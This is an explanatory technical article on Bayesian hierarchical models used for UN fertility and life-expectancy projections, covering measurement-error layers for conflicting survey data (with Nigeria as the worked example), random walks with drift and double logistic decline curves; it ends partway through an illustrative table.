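# Bayesian hierarchical forecasting of national indicators with measurement error and a drifting random walk

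## What these forecasts are for and how the model is built

A national indicator is a number that describes a country in a given year or five-year period, such as its fertility rate or life expectancy. Bayesian hierarchical forecasting is a statistical method for projecting one such indicator for many countries at once and estimating the probability that its future value will fall within a given range. Demographers and statisticians developed the best-documented versions for the United Nations. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the twenty-eighth edition of the UN's flagship population report, covers 237 countries or areas and runs to 2100.

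Demographers calculate the population totals in that report one year at a time, adding births and immigrants to the current population and subtracting deaths and emigrants, separately for each age and sex. This requires future rates of birth, death and migration. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, say that forecasting those rates is the hard part and the source of most of the uncertainty about future population. Climate researchers use the projections in their own models, and governments use them for planning. Alexander and Raftery (2024), in *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections*, report that a projected rise in Nigeria's population influenced investment in building elementary schools there. Adrian Raftery, a statistician at the University of Washington, led the academic side of the UN work.

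### Two indicators and their patchy data

The total fertility rate (TFR) is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her fertile years at the current age-specific birth rates. With five-year age groups, it is the sum of the groups' yearly birth rates multiplied by five. For example, rates of 0.04, 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01 births per woman per year sum to 0.40, so the TFR is 2.0. The TFR combines women of all ages in a single period, so it may not match any actual woman's life. Similarly, period life expectancy at birth is the average length of life in an imaginary group of newborns who face today's death rates at every age. Each indicator summarizes the rates for all ages in one number per country, which is far easier to forecast than dozens of separate rates.

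A country that registers nearly every birth and death can calculate fertility and mortality directly. Liu and Raftery (2018), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*, count only about 80 of the world's 200 or so countries that have done so reliably for a long time. The other 120 or so rely on surveys and censuses. For mortality, Raftery, Chunn and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Projections of Life Expectancy for All Countries*, found good registration data in 89 of 230 countries and areas. Another 49 had only estimates of child mortality, and 22 small areas had no recent data. The 2024 edition of the UN dataset nevertheless draws on 1,910 censuses and 3,189 national sample surveys, according to the Quality of Government Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which catalogues the dataset.

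Those sources often disagree. Nigeria's fertility figures come from censuses and several families of household surveys, some of which ask women about all their past births and so provide estimates for many earlier years. The figures scatter widely around the official UN series, in which fertility peaks at about 6.7 children per woman around 1980 and declines to about 5.7 by 2015. *Temporal models for demographic and global health outcomes in multiple populations* (Susmann, Alexander and Alkema, 2021) shows similar disagreement in Senegal's data on deaths before age five. Two leading international groups select and process those data differently, and their estimates of the country's past child mortality diverge.

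The series are also short. *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries* (Alkema, Raftery and colleagues, 2011) uses at most eleven five-year changes per country to estimate how its fertility declines, and fewer for many countries.

### Probabilities before and after the data

Bayesian statistics gives every unknown quantity a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before the data come in, and the posterior is the distribution after. Suppose a forecaster uses earlier years to estimate a country's TFR at 5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new survey reports 6.0, and its measurement error also has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the prior and the measurement error are both normal (bell-shaped), each estimate is weighted by one over its squared standard deviation. The two estimates here get equal weight, so the posterior centres on 5.5, and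 its standard deviation falls to 0.35. If the survey's error had a standard deviation of 1.0, the posterior would centre on 5.2.

Real models have too many unknowns for this kind of hand calculation. Liu and Raftery's fertility model has roughly 3,600, most of which are the true fertility rates, with thirteen five-year values for each of about 200 countries. Statisticians therefore approximate the posterior by simulation, using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The computer starts from a rough guess at every unknown, then redraws each one in turn, favouring values that fit the data, the prior and the current values of all the others. After thousands of such rounds, the analyst discards the early ones, which still depend on the guess, and keeps the rest as a sample from the posterior. If Nigeria's fertility in 2010 exceeds 6 in a tenth of the kept rounds, the posterior probability that it exceeded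 6 is about 10%.

To make a forecast, the computer uses the kept rounds to simulate trajectories, each of them one possible future path of the indicator. The UN Population Division simulates 2,000 for each country. The 80% prediction interval for 2050 is the range left after sorting the 2,000 values for that year and dropping the lowest 200 and the highest 200. This range should contain the actual value with a probability of 80%. Each interval applies to a single year, so the chance that a whole path stays inside its intervals from now until 2100 is lower than 80%.

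### A random walk with drift

Each trajectory is a random walk with drift, a series in which every value is the last one plus an average step (the drift) plus a random shock:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + g(x_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The symbol $x_t$ stands for the true value in year $t$, and $g(x_t)$ for the expected step at that level. The shock $\varepsilon_t$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the yearly shock. In the textbook version the drift is a constant. In these models it depends on the current level, because fertility tends to fall slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. For falling fertility $g$ is negative. (The fertility papers write the decline as a positive number and subtract it, which comes to the same thing.)

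An invented path, with $\sigma$ at 0.08, might run as follows.

| Year | TFR at start | Expected step | Shock | TFR at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | −0.10 | +0.04 | 4.94 |
| 2 | 4.94 | −0.10 | −0.07 | 4.77 |
| 3 | 4.77 | −0.11 | +0.02 | 4.68 |
| 4 | 4.68 | −0.11 | +0.13 | 4.70 |

Fertility rises in year 4 even though the drift is downward. The rise lasts because year 5 starts from 4.70 and nothing pulls the series back to where it would have been without the shock. A survey error doesn't affect later true values. If a survey in year 3 gives 4.3 when the true value is 4.68, year 4 still starts from 4.68. Shocks and survey errors can look identical in a plot of observed values.

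The equation treats each shock as independent of the one before. That was acceptable for five-year steps, but Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery (2022), in *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate*, found that in yearly data from some major countries, the correlation between one year's shock and the next was about 0.7. Their yearly version carries a fraction of each shock into the next year.

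### The four levels

Susmann and colleagues divide models of this family into a process model for the true value, which nobody observes, and a data model that links the true value to the published figures. Liu and Raftery's model has the same division, spread over four levels.

The first level describes the observations:

$$y_{c,t,j} \sim N(x_{c,t} + \delta_{c,j},\; s_{c,j}^2)$$

An observed value $y$ for country $c$ in year $t$ from source $j$ scatters around the true value $x$, with bias $\delta$ and standard deviation $s$. A bias of −0.5 means that the source comes out half a child too low on average. This is the measurement-error layer. (Papers variously write the true value as $f$, $\ell$ or $\eta$.)

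At the second level stand the true values, which follow the random walk, now with a country label:

$$x_{c,t+1} = x_{c,t} + g(x_{c,t} \mid \theta_c) + \varepsilon_{c,t}, \qquad \varepsilon_{c,t} \sim N(0, \sigma_{c,t}^2)$$

For both fertility and life expectancy, the drift curve $g$ is a double logistic curve, the sum of two S-shaped curves. Its parameters for country $c$ are $\theta_c$, five numbers for fertility and six for life expectancy. The $\sigma$ term has subscripts because the shocks can be larger at some levels of the indicator than at others. For fertility, this equation covers only the transition from high to low birth rates. Before the decline begins, Liu and Raftery use a random walk without drift, and after it ends they use a process that draws fertility towards a long-run level.

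Country parameters make up the third level:

$$\theta_c \sim h(\cdot \mid \psi)$$

Estimating five parameters from a dozen or fewer data points gives an unstable curve, as Raftery and colleagues point out in their 2014 paper. The model therefore treats each country's parameters as a draw from a world distribution $h$, which results in partial pooling. Alkema and colleagues describe the resulting estimates as weighted averages of a "world pattern" and the country's own data, much as the posterior in the survey example was a weighted average of prior and survey. Estimates for a country with a long record of decline depend mostly on its own history, while those for a country whose fertility has only just begun to fall depend almost entirely on data from other countries.

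The fourth level holds the world distribution's own parameters, $\psi$, which give the centre and spread of each country-level parameter across the world, and their priors:

$$\psi \sim \pi(\cdot)$$

In the life expectancy model, for example, one element of $\psi$ is the world average of the fastest five-year gain. Its prior centres on 2.93 years, the value in the UN's earlier medium-pace curve, and is wide enough that the data largely determine its estimate.

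The model estimates all this jointly, so data on any one part can change the estimates of the others. A new Nigerian survey changes the estimates of Nigeria's past fertility, which change its curve, then the world distribution and, very slightly, the forecast for Mozambique. The UN Population Division prevents data from places with fewer than 90,000 inhabitants from affecting the world distribution, though it still uses that distribution to inform their estimates.

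### From half a child to a probability

The UN used double logistic curves before it adopted any of the statistical methods. For each country, an analyst picked one of three preset curves for the decline in fertility and one of five for gains in life expectancy. Projected fertility stopped falling at 1.85 children per woman, and in countries already below that level it rose towards 1.85 by 0.05 every five years. To suggest a range, the UN published high and low variants that added or subtracted half a child per woman in every country and every future period, but it published no variants for life expectancy.

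Alkema and colleagues objected that the variants show how strongly population responds to fertility but not how likely either variant is. The band was also the same width for every country, as wide for one with complete birth records as for Nigeria, and the same for the next five years as for the 2090s. It was sometimes a reasonable guess. In Egypt the two variants fell close to the limits of the 80% interval that Raftery, Alkema and Gerland calculated, though nobody could have known this before such an interval was calculated.

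Probabilistic methods existed, but mostly for rich countries whose fertility had already settled at a low level. The best-known one for mortality, the Lee–Carter method, needs death rates by age for at least three periods, which many developing countries lack. In July 2004 Thomas Buettner, assistant director of the UN Population Division, approached Raftery. The demographer Shripad Tuljapurkar had suggested Raftery because of his work on the population dynamics of bowhead whales.

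The team kept the UN's curve but estimated each country's parameters from the data of all countries, and added the random shock. An expert meeting in December 2009 backed the fertility model almost unanimously, and the 2010 edition took its central forecast from the model and published the probabilities separately. Alkema and colleagues' paper appeared in 2011. Criticism of the long-run fertility level led to a revised version for the 2012 edition. Raftery, Chunn and colleagues applied the same approach to life expectancy in 2013, replacing the analyst's five choices with parameters that vary continuously between countries. *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections* (Ševčíková, Li and colleagues, 2015) records that the UN first released official probabilistic population projections for all countries in July 2014. In 2015 the UN made the method the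 basis of its main report.

These models still took the UN's estimates of the past as exact, so every trajectory for a country started from the same value, even where surveys disagreed about it. Liu and Raftery removed this assumption for fertility by adding a measurement-error layer, so each trajectory now starts from its own plausible version of the past. Liu and colleagues built the layer and the yearly time step into bayesTFR, the R package the UN uses for its fertility projections, and the UN adopted both in its 2022 edition. The UN still keeps the half-child variants as scenarios and plots them beside the prediction intervals.

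### The order of the work

The forecaster starts by modelling the errors in the observed series, because any movement not attributed to error counts as real change. Liu and Raftery estimate the bias and standard deviation of each source first, then treat them as fixed in the rest of the model. The next step is to specify the drift curve, which determines how much of a real change was expected and how much was a shock. The forecaster then decides which countries should inform one another and sets priors for the quantities that the data do not determine. The next steps are to fit the model by MCMC and simulate trajectories from the draws. To test the model, the forecaster hides the most recent years, forecasts them from the earlier ones and counts how many of the actual values fall inside the intervals. In practice, forecasters also return to earlier steps. For example, Liu and colleagues added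 the carry-over of shocks to the yearly fertility model after checking what a fitted version had left unexplained.

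## Describing the errors in the observed series

The measurement-error layer describes each source by a bias δ and a standard deviation s. If women don't report some births to interviewers, for example, a survey's birth figures will be too low for every year it covers, which is a bias. Random sampling of households makes the figures scatter and so adds to s. Nobody observes the true value, so the forecaster has to estimate δ and s by comparing the figures with some substitute for it.

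### The equations

Liu and Raftery start from the observation equation given earlier,

$$y_{c,t,j} \sim N(x_{c,t} + \delta_{c,j},\; s_{c,j}^2)$$

and add two regressions that predict the bias and the standard deviation from features of the source:

$$E[\delta_{c,j}] = w_{c,j}^{\top}\beta, \qquad E[s_{c,j}] = w_{c,j}^{\top}\gamma$$

Here $w_{c,j}$ lists the features of source $j$ in country $c$, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the regression coefficients. The two features are the origin of the data, such as a census, a birth register or a particular survey programme, and the method of calculation. A direct estimate adds up the births that women of each age report for a recent period. An indirect estimate infers the rate from less detailed information, such as how many children women of each age have ever had. A cohort estimate is the average number of children born to women who have reached the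 end of their fertile years. Each source is a combination of the two features, such as direct estimates from Nigerian censuses.

A survey figure can refer to any date between 1950 and 2015, but the model has one true value for each five-year period. Liu and Raftery assume that true fertility changes linearly between the midpoints of neighbouring periods. The yearly version of bayesTFR assigns each figure to the calendar year it falls in, so a figure dated mid-1975 counts for 1975.

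A normal distribution also gives some probability to negative fertility. *Bayesian Models in Population Projections and Climate Change Forecast* (Liu, 2021), the lead author's dissertation, reworks the method and cuts the distribution off at zero. This makes almost no difference at Nigerian fertility levels. For proportions and very low rates, modellers usually transform the data first.

### Nigeria's surveys, step by step

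Liu and Raftery estimate δ and s before they fit the rest of the model. As a substitute for the true value they use the UN's own published estimate, $u$, which they assume to be unbiased though not free of error. The average difference between a source's figures and the UN's is then an estimate of the source's bias:

$$E[y_{c,t,j} - u_{c,t}] = x_{c,t} + \delta_{c,j} - x_{c,t} = \delta_{c,j}$$

Suppose that an indirect estimate puts Nigeria's TFR at 6.9 at the start of 2010 (an invented figure). The UN's 2015 edition gives averages of 5.91 for 2005–2010 and 5.74 for 2010–2015. Linear interpolation between the midpoints of these periods, the starts of 2008 and 2013, gives a reference value of 5.84 for the start of 2010, so the difference is 1.06. The analyst calculates this difference for all 128 Nigerian figures and regresses the differences on the two features. The fitted value for each combination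 of features is its estimated bias, which is 0.75 for indirect estimates from the Malaria Indicator Survey.

A further regression gives the standard deviation. The analyst subtracts the fitted bias from each difference and drops the sign, which here leaves 0.31. A normally distributed quantity lies on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so multiplying by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.25, turns an average absolute distance into a standard deviation:

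$$\hat{s}_{c,j} = \sqrt{\pi/2}\; E\,|\,y_{c,t,j} - u_{c,t} - \hat{\delta}_{c,j}\,|$$

The invented figure contributes 0.39. Regressing all these values on the same features gives 1.09 for indirect estimates from the Malaria Indicator Survey. (The 2018 preprint prints the formula without the bias in one place, which would count the bias a second time as scatter. Liu gives the corrected version.)

The full results for Nigeria follow. DHS stands for the Demographic and Health Surveys, an international programme that also runs the Malaria Indicator Survey. MICS stands for the Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys, a programme of UNICEF, the UN children's agency. The combined error, $\sqrt{\hat{\delta}^2 + \hat{s}^2}$, is the typical size of the error in an uncorrected figure.

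| Source | Method | Number of figures | Average difference from UN | Fitted bias | Fitted s | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS | Direct | 28 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| DHS | Cohort | 10 | −0.26 | −0.48 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Census | Direct | 2 | 0.00 | −0.43 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Census | Cohort | 2 | −1.46 | −1.02 | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| MICS | Direct | 2 | −1.10 | −0.33 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
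| MICS | Cohort | 2 | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.89 | 1.28 |
| MICS | Indirect | 15 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Malaria Indicator Survey | Direct | 5 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Malaria Indicator Survey | Indirect | 30 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 1.32 |
| Nigerian nationwide surveys | Direct | 3 | −0.40 | −0.60 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Nigerian nationwide surveys | Cohort | 2 | −1.48 | −1.18 | 0.29 | 1.22 |
| Other surveys | Direct | 4 | −0.50 | −0.47 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
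| Other surveys | Cohort | 8 | −1.18 | −1.06 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Other surveys | Indirect | 15 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The regression adds one effect for each source and one for each method, with no separate parameter for each row. Direct DHS estimates have a bias of 0.11. Switching to the Malaria Indicator Survey adds 0.11 and switching to the indirect method adds 0.53, so indirect estimates from that survey have a bias of 0.75. The standard deviation is built up in the same way and rises from 0.38 to 1.09. Whatever the survey, a cohort estimate comes out about 0.59 below a direct one. The two direct MICS figures were on average 1.10 below the UN's, but the regression gives them a bias of only −0.33 because the other MICS and direct figures don't support a bias that large.

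The model can use these numbers to combine conflicting figures. Suppose a direct DHS estimate of 5.9 and the indirect estimate of 6.9 refer to the same date. Subtracting the biases gives 5.79 and 6.15. With the same weighting as in the earlier survey example, the DHS figure counts about eight times as much, so the combined estimate is 5.83, compared with 6.4 for a plain average of the raw figures. In the full model, the estimate also depends on fertility in neighbouring years. When s is larger, the model attributes more of a jump in the observed series to error and less to real change, although the split also depends on the priors.

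Liu and Raftery checked the method with 1,000 simulations. In each, they treated a path from Nigeria's posterior as the true history, generated survey figures around it using the fitted biases and standard deviations, and estimated the history again. The 95% intervals contained the assumed true value 95.1% of the time, and the 80% intervals 85.9%. The average error was about 0.26 children in the 1950s and about 0.1 from the 1990s to 2010. The method therefore recovers the true history when survey errors behave as the layer assumes. The simulations don't test whether real errors behave that way, because the simulated errors were generated under those assumptions.

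### Separating sampling error from the rest

Well-documented surveys publish a sampling error, calculated from the number of people interviewed and how the survey selected them. Liu and Raftery's layer does not use it and instead estimates one overall standard deviation per source. For the DHS in Nigeria, Liu found that this standard deviation was four to five times the published sampling error. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, sampling accounts for only about 4% to 6% of the estimated error variance. The rest includes misreported births, poor coverage and any random error in the UN reference. A forecaster who treated the published sampling error as the whole error would be far too confident about the past.

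A drawback of the single standard deviation is that it gives a small survey the same s as a large one from the same programme. Many models of health indicators therefore take the sampling variance as known and estimate only the remaining error. Susmann and colleagues describe one such model, which a UN inter-agency group uses to estimate deaths before age five. For countries with complete death registration, its error term contains only known random variation. For surveys, the error term also includes an estimated variance and an estimated bias, and the bias can change linearly where one source provides several figures.

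Alkema, Susmann and Ray (2024), in *Introducing the Normal-with-Optional-Shrinkage Data Model Class*, turn the idea into a general class of error layers, which they call "normal with optional shrinkage". They apply it to the share of married women aged 15 to 49 who use modern contraception. Because a share must lie between 0 and 1, they work on the logit scale, where a share $p$ becomes $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The error in each figure is a sum of up to four independent normal errors, so the variances add:

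$$s_i^2 = v_i^2 + \omega_{\text{source}}^2 + \omega_{\text{population}}^2 + \omega_i^2$$

The known sampling variance is $v_i^2$. All figures from one survey programme share the same source term. The population term applies only when a survey covered a slightly different group, such as ever-married women instead of currently married women. The last term is specific to each figure and accounts for outliers.

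The estimated source term is 0.19 for MICS and 0.015 for national surveys. In a country where 40% of married women use modern methods, these correspond to errors of about 4.6 and 0.4 percentage points. The term for national surveys is probably so small partly because the outlier term absorbs the errors of the worst surveys.

The model has no source term for DHS figures, so it includes only sampling error for them unless they are suspect for some other reason. This is hard to reconcile with what Liu found for fertility. The indicators differ in that a question about current contraceptive use doesn't depend on memory, while a birth history can go back decades. But that difference is a reason to check the assumption for each indicator rather than carry it over from another.

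### Outliers

Burundi's most recent national survey implied a large, sudden change in contraceptive use, which Alkema, Susmann and Ray think was probably measurement error. If a model assumes that errors are normally distributed, an error of six or eight standard deviations is almost impossible, so the estimated true value moves towards the outlying figure.

The model puts a horseshoe prior on the outlier error, whose standard deviation is roughly the product of $\tau$, which all figures share, and $\gamma_i$, which is specific to each figure. The data and a tight prior keep $\tau$ near zero, so the outlier error is close to zero for most figures. The prior on $\gamma_i$ has a very long tail, so when a figure lies far from the trend, its $\gamma_i$ can become large enough to offset the small $\tau$, and the figure then has little effect on the estimate. A third parameter limits how large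 the outlier error can get. In Burundi, the estimates stay smooth despite an outlying survey.

Only some figures get this term, because a real change in a good survey can also look like an outlier. The procedure first marks figures with documented problems, such as DHS surveys before 1990, which may have misclassified women who were pregnant or had just given birth. It then chooses a reference source for each country, DHS if there is one and otherwise the type with the most figures since 1990. Finally, it compares the reference figures with a smooth long-term trend and marks those among the 10% furthest from it. Only marked figures and those from outside the reference source can count as outliers. If a country's contraceptive use really did jump, the comparison with the trend could lead the model to give too little weight to the figures that show it.

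### When the reference is wrong

A measurement-error model with source biases needs an assumption about which source is right on average. Without it, raising every true value by half a child and lowering every bias by the same amount would not change the fit of the observation equation. The drift depends on the level of fertility, so it gives a little information about that level, but the estimated level otherwise depends on this assumption.

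Liu considers two alternatives to the UN estimates, the direct DHS figures and an average of everything available. The DHS figures have flaws, including large underestimates of fertility in some sub-Saharan countries, and an average has similar problems. The UN's analysts used all the sources, knew about many of their faults, and corrected or discounted them. Much of what they knew is now available only through their published estimates.

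This is a reasonable case, but the UN revises those estimates. Its TFR estimate for Nigeria in 2005–2010 was 5.32 in the 2008 edition, 5.61 in the 2010 edition, 6.00 in the 2012 edition, and 5.91 in the 2015 and 2017 editions. A revision of 0.6 is larger than the estimated standard deviation of a direct DHS figure. Any such revision also changes the difference between each survey figure for those years and the reference by the same amount.

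The reference isn't independent of the surveys, because UN analysts built it from the same surveys that the layer then measures against it. A survey they trusted will lie close to the UN line partly because they drew the line through it, so its estimated error may be too small. The reference now also relies partly on fitted models. *Estimating age-specific fertility rate in the World Population Prospects* (Chao, Kantorová and colleagues, 2023) describes the Bayesian model that the UN Population Division uses to estimate fertility by age from registers, surveys and censuses.

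If the reference is too high, the estimated biases are too low, and the model adjusts accurate surveys upwards. This may be happening in some places. The news article *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that researchers Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick believe UN figures lag behind recent falls in fertility and may overstate births in some African countries.

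### Too few figures, and figures that repeat each other

In the Nigeria table, direct estimates from nationwide surveys have the smallest standard deviation, s = 0.21. The regression estimates this value from three figures for that combination and from data on other combinations. Once the model has subtracted the bias, a figure's weight depends only on s, so each of these three figures counts more than three times as much as a direct DHS figure, a weighting few demographers would choose by hand.

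Liu and colleagues found a worse case in newer Nigerian data. Three indirect DHS figures, for 1969, 1974 and 1979, happened to lie very close to the UN's estimates, so the regression gave them a standard deviation of 0.09. A figure with that standard deviation gets as much weight as 18 figures with a standard deviation of 0.38. In a short example run with these three included, the 95% interval for Nigeria's fertility was 6.58 to 6.88 in 1979 and 4.83 to 6.32 in 2019. Recent years usually have wider intervals because later surveys have not yet covered them. Even so, probably no one knows Nigerian fertility in 1979 to within 0.15 children. When the team removed the three figures, the estimates changed, most of all for 1979.

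For combinations with few figures, bayesTFR now raises s to at least 0.1 and to at least half the size of the bias. In the table above, this would raise the standard deviation of cohort estimates from nationwide surveys from 0.29 to 0.59. The published example still has a value of 0.09, which is below the minimum, so the analyst should also check the fitted values.

The fertility layer treats all errors as independent, although the birth histories from one DHS survey supply figures for several years. Nigeria's 28 direct DHS figures, for example, come from far fewer than 28 surveys. The first rows of the UN dataset that comes with bayesTFR are six consecutive yearly estimates for Afghanistan, 1965 to 1970, all inferred from census data. If all six come from one census, a mistake in it affects them all. The shared bias δ captures only what is common to all surveys of a type over the whole period.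 The model therefore counts an error peculiar to one survey as several independent errors, which makes the interval for the past too narrow.

The contraceptive-use model allows for correlated errors in one programme, Performance Monitoring for Action (PMA), which returns to the same sampling areas each round. The errors of two PMA surveys $k$ years apart have a correlation of $\rho^k$, and Alkema, Susmann and Ray estimate $\rho$ at 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.57 to 0.94. At 0.80, the average of five yearly surveys is about as informative as 1.4 independent ones. In Ethiopia, modern contraceptive use was about 41% in a 2019 DHS survey and about 35% in a 2021 PMA survey. The model's estimates stay close to the DHS figure and above all the PMA surveys. Assuming independent errors would have given the PMA surveys more combined weight and pulled the estimates down.

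### China

Liu and Raftery's preprint covers every country with more than 100,000 inhabitants except China. After the one-child policy began in 1979, many Chinese families did not report births, in the hope of being allowed another child. Underreporting was especially severe in the late 1990s. The demographer Daniel Goodkind has argued that a 1991 decree worsened underreporting by holding local governments responsible for enforcing the policy, which gave them a reason to report fewer births. The clearest evidence of underreporting is that primary schools later enrolled substantially more children than the authorities had recorded as born.

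This breaks two assumptions of the layer. The layer has one constant bias per source, but the bias was much larger in some years than in others. Censuses and surveys also both depend on what families tell officials, so comparing them may not reveal the missing children. Enrolment figures can, and the UN uses them to correct its estimates. Liu and Raftery could have used enrolment-corrected estimates as their data, but thought that a country with such a large population needed a model that includes the enrolment data and their uncertainty. Liu mentions that scientists at the UN Population Division were developing such a model.

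Assuming constant bias and error variance is a general weakness, and China is the extreme case. Liu concedes that both may change over time in other countries too, but keeps them constant because letting them vary would complicate the model.

### Two stages or one joint fit

The model could in principle estimate the biases and standard deviations jointly with everything else. Liu and Raftery decided against this because a joint model would be harder to specify, program, debug and interpret, and they thought it unlikely to change the results much. They also note that their prediction intervals already contain about the right share of held-out values.

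Coverage can be good on average across 200 countries even if the errors in any one of them are large. Good coverage may also hide a weakness of the two-stage method, which passes each bias to the main model as a single number, as if it were certain. In the Nigerian regression that Liu and colleagues report, the effect of MICS on the bias is 0.72 with a standard error of 0.27. The main model ignores that uncertainty, which would widen the intervals for the past in a joint fit.

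Both approaches have been used to estimate child mortality. The Global Burden of Disease study first adjusts the observed figures towards sources its team considers reliable, then smooths them in later stages with error variances fixed in advance. The UN inter-agency group estimates bias, extra variance and the true values together. Susmann and colleagues note that the staged approach makes it hard to compare the study's assumptions with the UN group's.

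By 2022 Liu and colleagues had come to recommend a joint model as the next improvement, mainly because it would allow pooling. The current regressions treat each country separately, so if a type of survey has produced only three figures in Nigeria, its error there is estimated from those three alone, even if it has produced hundreds elsewhere. A pooled model would estimate a typical error for each type of survey across countries and let each country deviate from it only as far as its data justify. For a forecaster starting on a new indicator, the two-stage method is still a sensible first version, since a table like Nigeria's is easy to check for faults. Where many sources have only a handful of figures, the joint model is worth the extra work.

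### When published values can pass as exact

Leaving out the error layer amounts to setting every δ and s to zero and treating one published series as the truth. For example, Nigeria's TFR fell by 1.61 between 1980–1985 and 2005–2010 in the UN's 2008 edition, but by 0.85 in the 2015 edition. If the later figures are right, a model that took the 2008 edition's figures as exact would have started its forecast about 0.6 children too low and fitted its drift curve to a decline nearly twice as fast as the actual one.

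An error layer shows how uncertain the starting point of a forecast is. In a bayesTFR example for Burkina Faso, the 95% interval for fertility in 2020, the last year before the projections, was 3.9 to 6.2 children per woman. For Nigeria, adding the layer widened the intervals but left the central forecast about the same.

In countries that register almost every birth, treating the data as exact does little harm. Liu and Raftery's intervals for past fertility are very narrow for the United States, wider for Argentina, whose registration was poorer in the early years, and far wider for Botswana and Nigeria. Where registration is nearly complete, adding an error layer can even make the forecasts worse. Liu and colleagues noticed that their yearly model gave Switzerland wider prediction intervals than the old five-year model, although Swiss records are nearly perfect. The yearly model had compared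 each year's registered fertility with a straight line drawn between five-year UN averages, so it counted the ordinary ups and downs of Swiss fertility as measurement error.

They solved this with an option that sets the bias of a country's registration data to zero and the standard deviation to 0.0161. The Swiss forecast with this option was practically the same as the old one. They recommend the option for 27 countries, including most of western Europe, Japan and the United States, where registration often covers around 99% of births.

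## Choosing the curve that the drift follows

In a forecast to 2100, the shape of the drift curve usually matters more than any single shock, because the expected steps mostly go in one direction and add up, while shocks partly cancel out.

### Why the drift depends on the level

The simplest drift is a constant, and the Lee–Carter method for mortality uses one. It models the logarithm of the death rate $m$ at age $a$ in year $t$ as

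$$\ln m_{a,t} = \alpha_a + b_a k_t + e_{a,t}$$

Here $\alpha_a$ is the usual level at that age, $k_t$ is a mortality index for the year, $b_a$ is how strongly the age group responds to the index, and $e_{a,t}$ is an error. The index follows a random walk with the same expected step every year. The usual estimate of that step is the average of the past steps, which equals the total change divided by the number of steps, so it depends only on the first and last values in the series.

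Raftery and colleagues point out that a constant rate of change holds for a few decades at most, while the UN forecasts about 90 years ahead. The forecast also depends heavily on the reference period. In Latvia, male life expectancy rose from 62.5 years in 1950 to 66.3 in 1965, then fell to 64.1 over the next 15 years. A constant drift in life expectancy itself would imply a gain of 23 years over the next 90 if estimated from the earlier period, and a loss of 13 if estimated from the later one.

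A better guide is a plot of every country's steps against the level at which each step began. Raftery and colleagues plotted 1,738 five-year changes in male life expectancy from 158 countries. Gains were small where life expectancy was very low, largest in the middle of the range and small again at the top. The researchers attribute this pattern to the causes of death that countries control at each stage. Better hygiene and nutrition bring slow early progress, and mass immunization and economic development then save many infants and children. After that, most gains come from reducing deaths from heart disease, cancer and other illnesses of old age, which are harder to prevent.

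Fertility also falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, although Alkema and colleagues note that demographers disagree about why birth rates fall.

Forecasts also improve when the drift depends on the level. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) made 15-year fertility forecasts for 144 countries and territories, starting from 1995, 2000 and 2006, in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*. Extending each country's recent trend gave a median error of 12.6%. A regression pooled across countries, with a straight-line relation between current and future fertility, reduced this to 9.7%. Letting that relation bend at several fertility levels reduced it to 8.3%.

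Measurement error can distort a plot of steps against levels. Suppose true fertility falls from 5.0 to 4.9, but the published figure for the first period is 5.3. The plot then shows a fall of 0.4 at a level of 5.3, because the same error shifts both the level and the step. Errors in the other direction produce false rises at levels that are too low. With noisy data, it is better to plot estimates of the true value than raw survey figures.

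### The double logistic curve for fertility

The fertility curve is the difference between two S-shaped curves. The expected fall over five years at level $x$ is

$$-g(x) = \frac{d}{1+\exp\left(-\frac{2\ln 9}{\Delta_3}\left(x-\Delta_4-\frac{\Delta_3}{2}\right)\right)} - \frac{d}{1+\exp\left(-\frac{2\ln 9}{\Delta_1}\left(x-U+\frac{\Delta_1}{2}\right)\right)}$$

where $U = \Delta_1+\Delta_2+\Delta_3+\Delta_4$ is the level at which the decline starts. The five parameters are easier to read in the order in which a country passes through them. The last column gives values for an invented country.

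| Parameter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | Upper limit on the fall in five years | 1 child |
| $\Delta_1$ | Range of TFR over which the decline speeds up | 1 (from 6.0 to 5.0) |
| $\Delta_2$ | Range over which it runs close to full speed | 2 (from 5.0 to 3.0) |
| $\Delta_3$ | Range over which it slows down | 1.5 (from 3.0 to 1.5) |
| $\Delta_4$ | Level at which it has slowed to a tenth of $d$ | 1.5 |

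The S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-u})$ equals 0.1 at $u=-\ln 9$ and 0.9 at $u=\ln 9$, so it climbs from 10% to 90% of its height over a range $2\ln 9$ wide. Multiplying the input by $2\ln 9/\Delta$ makes that range $\Delta$ wide.

In the example, the two S-curves have their midpoints at TFRs of 5.5 and 2.25. At a TFR of 6.0, the curve centred on 2.25 is almost 1 and the curve centred on 5.5 is 0.9, so the expected fall is 0.10. The expected fall is $1-0.5=0.50$ at a TFR of 5.5 and $0.994-0.001=0.99$ at 4.0, then drops back to 0.50 at 2.25 and 0.10 at 1.5. If $\Delta_2$ were only 0.5, the S-curves would overlap and the expected fall would never exceed 0.91, so $d$ is an upper limit that a country may not reach.

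The next table follows the expected path, without shocks and with rounding at each step.

| Five-year period | TFR at start | Expected fall | TFR at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 0.10 | 5.90 |
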